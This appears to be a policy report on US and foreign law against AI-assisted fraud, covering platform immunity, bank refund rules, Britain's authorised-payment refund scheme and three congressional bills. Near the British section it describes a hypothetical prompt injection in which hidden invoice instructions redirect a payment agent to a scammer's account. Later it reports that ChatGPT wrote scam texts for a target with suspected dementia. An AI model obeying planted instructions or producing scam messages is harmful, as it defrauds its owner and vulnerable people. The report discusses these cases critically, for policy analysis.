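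The protection does not cover material that the platform itself creates, even in part. It also does not block federal criminal charges, so prosecutors could charge a platform that knowingly joined in a fraud. The exception for criminal law does not extend to the FTC's civil cases, so the agency faces much the same obstacle as a private plaintiff.

Section 230 does not distinguish between free posts and paid advertisements. Platforms argue that an advertiser's words and pictures remain the advertiser's, whoever pays to display them. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, invoked Section 230 against a suit over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). In a proposed class action by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in advertisements, a California federal judge called Meta's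 arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

Plaintiffs have had more success when they sue over a platform's own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two users sued Meta over scam advertisements. The federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that Section 230 barred several of their claims, including negligence. It did not bar their claim that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against such advertisements, because that duty came from the promise itself. The users still had to prove that Meta had made the promise and broken it, and a company can avoid such claims by promising less.

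Under a broader theory, which the FTC adopted in its 2026 notice, a platform's choice of audience for an ad is the platform's own conduct. Even if the advertiser writes the false claim, the platform finds the people most likely to believe it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about videos, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a version of this theory. It reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some of platforms' choices about content as speech under the First Amendment.

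*Anderson* is the only appellate decision on the FTC's side, according to TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes the FTC's plan, argues that publishers have always chosen what to recommend, so a law that protects publishing must protect recommendations. It also points out that the statute's definitions cover services that pick, filter and organize content, which is a strong argument from the text. TechFreedom predicts that even the biggest platforms would fail if people could sue over recommendations. This is less convincing for advertisements, because a platform can identify its paying advertisers and charge them for the cost of checking.

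Congress could settle the question by amending Section 230. The U.S. Senate's *SCAM Act* (2026) would make an exception to it and states that courts have read its protection "too broadly". Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization, recommends new legal duties for platforms and voice-cloning services, such as checking customers' identities and responding to fraud reports by a deadline. It argues that Section 230 would not block these duties, because a company would be liable for its own failure to carry them out. That argument is stronger for identity checks than for a duty to monitor content, which comes closer to treating the platform as a publisher. The argument matters most for state laws, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, while Congress can write its own exceptions.

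### Refunds from banks

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers transfers from consumers' accounts by debit card, online banking and payment apps. When a customer reports an unauthorized transfer, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. In most cases, it can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem. It is at most $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 after that. The cap is lifted only for later transfers that the customer could have prevented by reporting an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank statement that showed it. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, does not raise these limits.

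None of this applies to authorized payments. When Congress passed the Act in 1978, the obvious danger was a thief with a stolen card. Federal law imposes no general duty on banks to refund authorized payments, whereas Britain requires banks to refund many victims. American banks may give refunds voluntarily, and since 2023 the rules of Zelle, a payment network that large banks own, have required them for some impostor scams.

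The Act also excludes traditional wire transfers between banks, which often carry the largest sums. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern those transfers and require customers to pay for wires they order. If a thief orders the wire, the bank must refund it unless it followed in good faith a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York let the state's attorney general argue in a case against Citibank that the federal Act covers part of a wire that a thief orders online, but that argument would not help customers who order the wire themselves.

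### A $9,000 wire after a call in a cloned voice

Suppose a 62-year-old woman in Ohio gets a call in what sounds like her son's voice. The caller says he caused a car crash and needs $9,000 for bail within the hour. She goes to her bank, wires the money to the account he gives her, and learns that evening that her son was at work all day. The caller had cloned her son's voice from a video on social media.

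Prosecutors could charge the caller with wire fraud if the call or the transfer crossed a state line. If the call was part of a campaign aimed at people over 55, the maximum sentence would be 30 years, although a judge would normally impose far less for a single loss of this size. Prosecutors might add a charge of aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two-year sentence, for using the son's identity. The owner of the receiving account is easier to find than the caller, but prosecutors could charge that person only with proof that he or she knew about the fraud. Some account holders are themselves scam victims who believe they are passing on money for a friend.

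The mother could sue the caller for fraud. She could also sue under the robocall law for her $9,000 loss, which a judge could triple to $27,000. The FTC could sue under section 5, but not under the impersonation rule, because the caller posed only as a private person. The rule would apply if a second man had come on the line and claimed to be a police officer. These claims are worth little unless somebody identifies the caller and finds the money.

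She would have a poor chance of winning a suit against the companies involved. Section 230 would probably block a claim against the social network for hosting a genuine video of her son. A suit against the voice-cloning service would raise largely untested questions, including whether Section 230 protects a tool that turns a user's text into speech. She would also need to show that the service owed her a duty of care. The provision on suppliers that the FTC abandoned might have helped the agency sue the service, if the service had reason to know what its customer was doing.

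Under Article 4A, the bank that received the wire can usually rely on the account number without checking that the name on the order matches the account, and it is generally liable for a mismatch only if it knew of one. The sender's own bank, which followed her instruction, can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the request often fails once somebody has withdrawn or moved it. If the wire went abroad, federal rules usually give her 30 minutes after payment to cancel, as long as the recipient has not yet received the money.

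The refund would depend on how the same $9,000 left her account:

| How the money left | Main law | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| She orders a wire | Article 4A | She does |
| She sends it through a payment app linked to her bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act, as an authorized payment | She does, unless the network's own rules require a refund |
| The caller tricks her into revealing a login code and sends it through the app | Electronic Fund Transfer Act, as an unauthorized payment | The bank, except for up to $50 if she reports it within two business days |
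| The caller uses the code to order a wire | Article 4A, and possibly the federal Act | Depends mainly on the bank's security procedure |

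## Anti-scam rules other countries adopted first

A British customer who sent a similar sum to a scammer's account in Britain would normally get nearly all of it back. Since October 7, 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most consumers who lose money through an authorized payment. Australia, Singapore and the European Union have imposed duties on companies or made them bear losses in other ways. These rules are the closest existing test of what Congress is considering, but so far only the British one has produced much evidence.

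### Britain's refund rule

The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay by bank transfer within the country. The customer's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. (APP stands for "authorised push payment", the British term for such transfers.) Before the rule, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had given the scammer an account.

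The refund is capped at £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the rules took effect, partly to protect the finances of payment companies. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) projected that the lower cap would cover 99.8% of scams in full. The customer's bank may also deduct up to £100.

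A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent. The regulator limits this exception to four failures: ignoring a warning, reporting the scam late, not answering the bank's questions, and not agreeing to a police report. Banks cannot use the exception, or deduct the £100, if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

The rule does not cover international transfers, card payments, cash or cryptocurrency, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *APP fraud and other scams involving authorised payments or withdrawals*. It also does not cover payments to an account the customer controls, or claims made more than 13 months after the last payment.

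Suppose a man in Leeds transfers £100,000 to a fake investment firm's account at another British bank. He reports it promptly, and his bank does not deduct the £100 excess. The bank must refund £85,000 and can recover £42,500 of that from the receiving bank. He loses £15,000 unless his bank pays more than the cap, as some do. If the scammer had instead told him to send the money through his own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, he would have been owed nothing under the rule, and his bank would have had less financial reason to stop the payment.

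### Refunds and losses since 2024

In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). But companies accepted only about 301,500 of about 438,300 claims as eligible. Frontier Economics found that the refunded share of all losses from such scams within Britain rose from 54% to 65%. The increase was modest because most large banks had already been refunding many victims under a voluntary code. Rates still ranged from 21% to 94% between companies, partly because of differences in record-keeping.

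In the first year of the rule, the value of scam payments was also about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year less. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

By contrast, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded a 19% rise in losses from authorized payments in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

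Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources date scams. Frontier Economics assigns a scam to the month it happened, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger businesses.

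This explanation fits 2026 less well. Cases rose 25% in the first half of that year, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which buyers usually discover quickly. Refunds under the rule also reached a quarterly record of £72.6 million in early 2026. The evaluation's data end in September 2025, before this rise, so the first-year fall may already have reversed.

### Why a fall in losses does not prove that the rule worked

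Britain's refund rule applied to every company from the same day, so there was no similar group without the rule for comparison. Losses can also fall for other reasons. In Australia, reported scam losses fell by about 26% in 2024, from A$2.74 billion to A$2.03 billion, although the country had no general refund rule and had not yet passed its new scam law. If Australia had introduced British-style refunds in January 2024, this drop would have made them look very successful.

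A comparison with 2023 could also understate the rule's effect, because British losses might have risen without it. Online payments were growing and scammers were getting better AI tools. Frontier Economics thinks this is likely but could not estimate the size of the difference.

Comparing companies gives better evidence of the rule's effect. The five companies that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut. This pattern would be expected if the rule mattered, because the companies with the most scam money had the largest new bills to avoid. But unusually high rates tend to fall toward the average anyway, and some of these companies had weak controls they might have improved without a new law.

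Interviews somewhat strengthen the case for the rule. One company that had not previously joined the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection software, payment holds and warnings. Companies that have to pay for a rule have little reason to exaggerate its benefits. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's announcement attributed the whole £73 million to the rule, which the evidence does not support.

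Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the added losses offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from an estimated £59 million to £153 million, but that growth had begun in 2023. The evaluation's total also already includes many of these payments.

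### Careless customers, slower payments and costs

Before the rule took effect, many companies predicted that customers would take less care if they expected a refund, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). Since then, banks have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer was careless. The regulator takes this as a sign that behavior has not changed much, but the figure is weak evidence. Banks told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers was hard to use, and one company rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground while others never used it.

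A more useful survey from January 2025 found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so it could not have made the rest careless. Carelessness could still become a problem as more people learn about refunds. Proven false claims by customers made up 0.5% of the value claimed, though a few companies suspected more than they could prove.

Banks now delay or question more payments, mainly risky ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of Britain's instant payment system has kept growing, and Frontier Economics found little sign of wider harm to consumers or businesses. However, growth in total payments doesn't measure how many honest customers had to wait.

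The rule's cost is easier to estimate. Companies spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. Their total refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

That estimate is uncertain. Frontier Economics also tried adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracting the £39 million rise in international losses. The results ranged from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still considers a benefit more likely, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule, and the calculation puts no value on the distress that victims avoided.

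For most companies, annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. A small payment company with many scam victims could struggle to cover an increase that large.

Banks object most strongly to paying for crimes that begin elsewhere. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the trade association UK Finance accepts that refunds have helped victims but says they are not stopping the fraud, and it wants tougher duties for social media companies. Its figures for early 2026 support part of this argument. Online platforms were the starting point for 58% of cases and 33% of losses, while telephone networks accounted for 16% of cases and the same share of losses. Even a rule that stopped all fraud starting on platforms would therefore have prevented only about a third of the losses.

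According to its published timetable, the Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting annual data about the platforms and services that scammers use, and to decide in May 2027.

AI agents that make payments for their owners create a newer problem. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices. A scammer hides instructions in an invoice for the agent to pay a different bank account. The bank could argue that the owner authorized the payment by letting the agent settle invoices. But the refund rule covers scams that deceive "a consumer", and here the scammer deceived only software. A refund law that Congress wrote in similar terms would have the same gap.

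### Australia's duties for three industries

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It covers banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, which must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, share reports of them, and respond to customers who complain. This avoids the British banks' complaint that only one industry pays, but somebody has to decide how much each company contributed to a loss.

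In Australia, a victim can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, through a free complaints service or in court. In Britain, the victim does not have to show that the bank did anything wrong. Australian companies can also face civil penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The maximum can be higher for the largest companies, because the law also allows penalties based on turnover or what the company gained.

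Little of this is in force. The government formally applied the framework to the three industries in May 2026, and companies had to join the complaints service by September 1. Most of the duties start on March 31, 2027, and others should follow by the end of 2027, according to the financial regulator ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. There are no results to measure yet, and the duties cannot explain the fall in Australian losses in 2024 because they had not begun.

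Australia's government has also proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Victims would not have to wait for a full investigation, which might cost more than the refund. In its *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), the Australian Banking Association responded that the rules should make the country a "less, not more attractive target for scammers" and keep encouraging customers to be careful. British data give some support to each side. Proven false claims are rare in Britain, but the number of low-value scams rose in 2025, and nobody has established why.

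### Singapore's loss-sharing rules and its order to Meta

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing scams in which an offender uses a fake website to steal login details and then takes the money. The bank bears the whole loss if it neglected any of its listed duties, such as sending immediate alerts or imposing a 12-hour wait before a newly activated security token can be used for high-risk actions. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block scam text messages as required, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer does.

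Singapore's framework is a useful model for dividing a loss between industries, but it covers only unauthorized payments. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act already gives American customers better protection against those.

Singapore's government has dealt with platforms separately. In September 2025, police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta to act against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages that impersonated senior officials. The order called for measures such as wider use of facial recognition and faster review of reports from users in Singapore. Meta risked a fine of up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each further day of noncompliance. Meta's annual revenue exceeds US$160 billion, so the threat of stricter orders probably matters more than the fine.

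Reported scam cases in Singapore fell by 26% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, and losses fell by about 13%, to S$456 million, according to police. The order to Meta came later, so it cannot have caused these declines. The loss-sharing framework probably contributed little, because victims made the transfers themselves in about four out of five scam cases in 2024.

### Platform liability in the European Union

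The European Union's new Payment Services Regulation would divide responsibility between banks and platforms. A bank would have to refund a customer deceived by a scammer posing as that bank, if the customer reported the scam to the police and the bank. It would also owe refunds in some other cases, such as when its check that the account name matches the account number failed. This is narrower than the British rule, which also covers scammers who pose as relatives or sell fake investments.

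A bank that had refunded a customer could then recover the money from an online platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, according to the law firm Linklaters. In the United States, such a warning generally makes no difference to a platform's liability under Section 230. A weakness of the European version is that a platform would owe nothing if a scammer replaced each advertisement before anybody reported it.

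A second duty would require large platforms and search engines to accept advertisements for financial services only from companies authorized to offer them in the country concerned (Lewis Silkin, 2025). This is the closest European counterpart to the SCAM Act's approach to advertising. It could block a fake investment firm's advertisements before anyone is defrauded, but it would not affect advertisements for fake shops.

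The technology industry opposes the liability rule. Its trade association CCIA Europe said the deal sided with "Big Banks and Telcos" and would make it easier for fraudsters to continue, according to Finextra. The claim about fraudsters is hard to accept without evidence, because a platform that must repay losses has a clear reason to remove reported scams. A more plausible risk is that platforms would also remove honest advertisements to avoid paying.

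Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the regulation in November 2025. The Parliament's economic committee approved it on May 5, 2026, by 50 to 2 with two abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The member states and the full Parliament still had to formally adopt the text, and companies would then have a transition period before they had to comply.

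## Bills to punish fraud committed with AI

Three bills in the current US Congress focus on scammers, whereas the rules in Britain, Australia, Singapore and the European Union mostly put pressure on banks, telephone companies and platforms. Each bill has sponsors from both parties, who treat AI as a reason for new law.

| | AI Fraud Deterrence Act | AI Scam Prevention Act | AI Fraud Accountability Act |
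|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 6306 | S. 3495 | S. 3982 and H.R. 7786 |
| Introduced | November 25, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | March 4, 2026 |
| Enforcer | Justice Department | FTC, and the FCC for calls and texts | Justice Department and FTC |
| Longest prison term | 3 to 30 years, as under current law | None | 3 years |
| Protection for speech | Satire and parody of officials, if labeled | No specific clause | Parody, satire, journalism and other protected speech |
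| Last known action | Referral to House Judiciary | Referral to Senate Commerce | Referral to committees in both chambers |

### Higher fines for AI-assisted fraud

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025). An earlier bill of the same name, U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2024), expired with the previous Congress. The current bill opens by describing two attacks on senior officials. In May 2025, hackers broke into the personal phone of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and used AI to imitate her voice in calls to senators, governors and business leaders. In July, somebody used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to call three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

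The bill would add clauses on AI to the laws against mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, money laundering and the impersonation of federal officials. Anyone who committed one of these crimes "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" would face a higher maximum fine. The maximum would be $1 million for mail fraud, wire fraud or impersonating a federal official, and $2 million for bank fraud. For most money laundering, it would be $1 million or three times the sum involved, whichever is greater.

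The bill would keep the current maximum prison terms of 20 years for mail fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, 30 for bank fraud, and 3 for posing as an official. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, instead describes an increase in maximum prison time.

The higher fines would also matter less than they seem to. A federal court can already fine an individual up to $250,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. A $1 million ceiling for wire fraud would therefore raise the maximum fine only when the gain and the loss are both under $500,000. The fine goes to the government, and repaying the victims takes priority, so an offender who has spent the money may never pay any of the fine.

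The bill would double the maximum fine for mail or wire fraud that affects a financial institution, from $1 million to $2 million, whether or not the offender used AI. The separate AI clause would set lower maximums of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, so a defendant who used AI to defraud a bank could argue that those apply instead. A court would probably reject that argument, but a committee could easily remove the ambiguity during markup.

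The definition of AI comes from a 2020 law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That would include a translation app and probably a phone's predictive text. Prosecutors would have to prove the intent required for the underlying crime, but the text does not require them to prove that the offender knew a tool used AI.

The speech clause applies only to the impersonation of officials. It protects satire, parody and other expression if the content clearly discloses that it is not authentic. A satirist who omitted the disclosure could still raise a First Amendment defense. Besides imitation, the existing offense requires the impersonator to act as an official or try to obtain something in that role.

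Dunn justified the bill by saying that "our laws must keep up" with AI, according to *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), an NBC News report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The report gives some evidence that the problem is growing: AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, said AI had produced about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. This growth does not show that current maximum sentences are too low. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, a page on PolicySoup's unofficial tracker.

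### A ban on impersonation and on helping impersonators

The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, would make it illegal to deceptively impersonate a business or government body, or to copy anyone's image or voice with intent to defraud. It would also ban giving "substantial assistance" to a person who does either, but it includes no criminal penalties.

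A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek refunds and civil penalties faster. The part on governments and businesses largely repeats the FTC's impersonation rule, which the agency can withdraw, but would put it in a statute that only Congress could repeal. The part on individuals would cover callers who pose as a grandchild, which the current rule does not.

The bill's clause on assistance would revive much of the supplier provision that the FTC set aside in December 2024. A helper would be liable if it knew, or "should reasonably know", what the other person was doing. The FTC's existing telemarketing rule covers only helpers who know of the violation or deliberately avoid knowing. Under the bill, a voice-cloning company could be liable for a fraud it had failed to notice. Technology groups objected to the same liability in the FTC's version.

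The bill would write the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices in telephone calls into law, so trial judges could no longer reject it. Anyone using AI to imitate a human in a call or text would have to disclose it at the start. Scammers will ignore this duty, but it would let the authorities act against an undisclosed AI call without proving fraud. They would still have to find the caller. Honest businesses would bear most of the cost of complying.

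The bill also makes an exception to Section 230, but only for the telemarketing law and the FTC's rules under it. The ban on impersonation is a separate provision, so a platform accused of giving substantial assistance to an impersonator could still invoke Section 230.

The bill does not define AI. This hardly matters for the ban on copying a voice, which applies however the offender makes the copy, but a company subject to the disclosure duty would need to know whether its automatic replies count as AI that imitates a human. The bill also has no clause protecting satire, though an impressionist has no intent to defraud.

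Another provision would have an advisory group of agencies, retailers, telephone companies, wire-transfer services and consumer organizations prepare training materials for the employees who see victims make payments. A further provision would have the FTC report to Congress every year on the number and types of AI scams it had identified. These reports would usefully add to the limited official data, but the FTC would face the same difficulty as the FBI, whose count depends on victims noticing that AI was used.

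### How the AI Fraud Accountability Act would work

Of the three bills, only the AI Fraud Accountability Act would create a new federal crime. Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced it, and Florida Representatives Vern Buchanan, a Republican, and Darren Soto, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill. Both senators sit on the Commerce Committee, which has their bill, according to *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), from Blunt Rochester's office.

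The new crime would go into section 223 of the Communications Act, where Congress put the offense of publishing intimate deepfakes in 2025. Under the text from U.S. Congress, prosecutors would have to prove four things:

1. The defendant falsely posed as somebody in a "digital impersonation".
2. The defendant meant people to take the impersonation as genuine.
3. The defendant intended to defraud a person of money, a document or something else of value.
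4. The impersonation took place in interstate or foreign communications.

The fraud would not have to succeed. Police and intelligence agencies could still use such impersonations in lawful operations.

A digital impersonation is a visual or audio depiction that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. The person depicted may be real and identifiable, or imaginary. Covering imaginary people is important because many scammers invent a character, such as an AI-generated "Officer Daniels" or a nonexistent lover on a video call.

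The depiction can be made with AI or any other software or technology, including an ordinary photo editor. But the definition covers only images and sound, so a scammer who uses a chatbot to write love letters and attaches a stranger's unaltered photograph would not commit the new offense. Writing text is the most common use of AI in the scam compounds studied so far, so the bill would miss a large share of AI scams.

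The realism test could also cause problems, because a crude deepfake can deceive a frightened or confused victim yet fail the test if a reasonable person could tell it was fake. Defense lawyers could cite the experiment in which listeners identified most voice clones, and prosecutors could reply that those listeners knew some voices were fake.

The maximum penalty would be three years in prison, a fine, or both. Threatening to commit the offense in order to intimidate or extort would carry the same penalty. A convicted offender would also forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime, such as computers.

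The bill would also ban the same conduct under civil law and have the FTC enforce the ban. As under the Klobuchar and Capito bill, the FTC could sue for refunds and civil penalties. The agency would have to prove intent to defraud, which it does not normally have to do in a deception case. The bill has no clause on suppliers. It would extend to the new crime an existing defense for companies that only provide access to a network they do not control.

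Within 30 days of enactment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would convene a working group on detecting, preventing and tracing digital impersonations. Its members would come from the Justice Department, the FTC, police forces, research, and industries including banking, health care, telecommunications and social media. NIST would hold at least one public workshop, publish recommendations within a year, and review them annually. The group would end after ten years. Companies would not have to follow the recommendations, and the bill provides no money for the work.

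The FTC would have 90 days to list the ten foreign countries where the most violations originate, and could then seek agreements with their governments. The attorney general would review existing agreements with police in those countries within a year and at least every five years after that. The list may be hard to draw up, because callers hide their location and victims often can't tell whether a voice was fake.

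A final clause provides that the bill does not restrict parody, satire, journalism or other speech that the First Amendment protects. This clause does not require a label, unlike the one in the Lieu and Dunn bill.

*Legislation Modernizes Federal Law to Protect Americans from Digital Fraud*, from Rep. Vern Buchanan's office, lists the bill's supporters, including Microsoft, AARP, the National Consumers League, the Bank Policy Institute, the Business Software Alliance, the American Association of Senior Citizens and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Technology companies, banks and consumer groups seldom agree about fraud legislation, but they probably support this bill partly because it would impose hardly any duties on banks or software companies. Despite this support, PolicySoup's *S. 3982 (119th)* showed the Senate bill still in committee in July 2026, with no committee activity recorded.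 The House bill had also stalled in committee.

### What a separate offense would add to wire fraud

Almost anyone who committed the new offense would also commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years. At the Senate Aging Committee's July 2026 hearing on AI and fraud, Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, said that "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI". He noted in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) that regulators have relied on existing laws because no national law deals specifically with deepfake fraud. He did not oppose a new offense, but he recommended education, better coordination between agencies, and technology for detecting fakes and recording where media came from.

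The sponsors argue that the law should be explicit. Buchanan says the bill "makes clear that if you use AI to defraud Americans, you will be prosecuted". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that Congress did not design existing fraud laws for a time when anyone with a laptop can clone a voice within minutes. That is true, but the wire fraud statute already covers fraud committed with a cloned voice. A clearer law would help most if prosecutors had been losing or avoiding AI cases because of doubts about existing law, and the sponsors have not cited any such case.

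Wire fraud law has some small gaps. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the Supreme Court has read "property" narrowly in recent years. The new offense also covers documents and other things of value, so it might make it easier to convict a person who imitated Rubio's voice to obtain a confidential memo, with no money at stake. Prosecutors could probably also charge both crimes together, or offer the lesser one in a plea bargain.

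For a scam like the one in which an Ohio mother wired $9,000 after a call in her son's cloned voice, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the caller's maximum fine from $250,000 to $1 million. Under the AI Fraud Accountability Act, prosecutors could add a charge carrying up to three years in prison to one that already carries up to 20 or 30. Neither change would matter much for a $9,000 loss, and federal sentencing guidelines have long recommended extra time for fraud by sophisticated means. None of the three bills would require a bank to refund the mother.

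Both Senate bills would make a larger difference in her case by letting the FTC sue the caller for posing as a private individual, and the Klobuchar and Capito bill would also let it pursue the voice-cloning service. These civil powers are a stronger argument for the bills than the new crime, which gets more attention. Congress could close the gap in the FTC's rule without creating a new crime.

Deterrence is the remaining argument for harsher treatment. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A scammer who isn't deterred by a possible 20-year sentence is unlikely to be deterred by three more years or a larger fine. The new offense might still help by signaling to police and prosecutors that these cases deserve their time.

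### Proving that the offender used AI

Prosecutors would have to prove the use of AI to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt before a court could impose the Lieu and Dunn bill's higher fines. The broad definition would make this fairly easy when police have seized the offender's devices or obtained records from an AI company. But it would also make the distinction less meaningful, because the higher fines would become the usual penalty if most scammers use a chatbot or translation tool.

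Under the AI Fraud Accountability Act, prosecutors would need to show that the voice or face was convincing and was produced by technology, though not necessarily by AI. This would be harder to prove for a telephone call, which often leaves no evidence except the victim's memory, than for a deepfake advertisement, which usually leaves a file that experts can examine.

Ferraro describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly sent $9,000 in bail money in February 2020 after hearing what he believed was a clone of his son's voice. He may have been right, but a human mimic on a poor connection could also have fooled a panicked father, and a jury could reasonably doubt that the voice was cloned.

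Detection software may help if there is a recording. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told the same hearing that no single "deepfake detector" can solve the problem and that banks need several independent signals (Benda, 2026, *Testimony of Paul Benda*). He was discussing how banks protect their customers, and a criminal trial requires a higher standard of proof. A detector that works on this year's voice clones may also miss next year's. The proposed working group could help by setting out how investigators should preserve and test recordings.

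Because of these problems, prosecutors would use the new offense less often, but they could still charge scammers with wire fraud, which requires no proof about AI. The new offense would work best against fake celebrity endorsements and recorded video calls, and rather poorly against live family-emergency calls, one of the sponsors' main examples.

### Offenders outside the United States

The AI Fraud Accountability Act expressly covers offenses committed abroad. Wire fraud law already covers a call from Myanmar to a telephone in Ohio, so the provision would matter more in cases with a weaker connection to American networks, such as a deepfake call between two foreign countries made as part of a fraud on an American company.

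Getting custody of the offender is harder. A foreign government has to find and arrest the person and agree to an extradition, and a new American offense does not compel it to do so. The sponsors try to address this through the bill's provisions on cooperation. Nils Mueller of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which supports the bill, said it would give law enforcement "cross-border tools to pursue scam criminals who operate far beyond U.S. borders".

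Those tools are modest. The FTC can already negotiate agreements with foreign agencies, subject to the State Department's approval, and the bill would tell it to focus on ten countries without requiring any agreements. Some governments would welcome the help, but others have officials who profit from scam compounds or do not control the territory where the compounds operate. An annual public report on which countries cooperate might put some pressure on this second group of governments.

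The definition of the offense would also cover a trafficked worker whom guards in a scam compound force to appear on a video call with an AI-generated face. The worker could claim duress, and American prosecutors would have little interest in the case. Still, the bill has no exception for forced labor and sets the same penalties for a captive worker as for the owner of the compound.

### Whether AI companies should answer for scams

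Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America most directly challenged the approach of punishing only the scammer. In *The AI Deception Machine*, his testimony for the July hearing, Winters (2026) accused AI companies of "aggressively marketing and deploying powerful tools with little regard for foreseeable harm". He wanted agencies to pursue companies further up the chain, "not merely chase individual scammers after victims have already lost money". His long list of recommended bills includes none of the three discussed here.

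Winters's case depends on companies being able to foresee the misuse. His organization's researchers asked ChatGPT for scam text messages in 2025, and it produced them even for a target with suspected dementia. More recent tests have also found models that would run scams. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that most did not check whether the speaker had consented. In July 2026 the federation asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate another voice-cloning company, Speechify.

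He recommended that Congress require companies to verify identity and consent before letting users create realistic images or voices of real people. He also asked for standards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and opposed any new legal immunity for AI developers. At the hearing, Winters praised a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that would require companies to disclose when customers are dealing with AI, safeguard sensitive conversations and address deceptive design. He said it would be a step toward "making sure those tech companies are pulling their weight", according to Kelly's office (*At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*).

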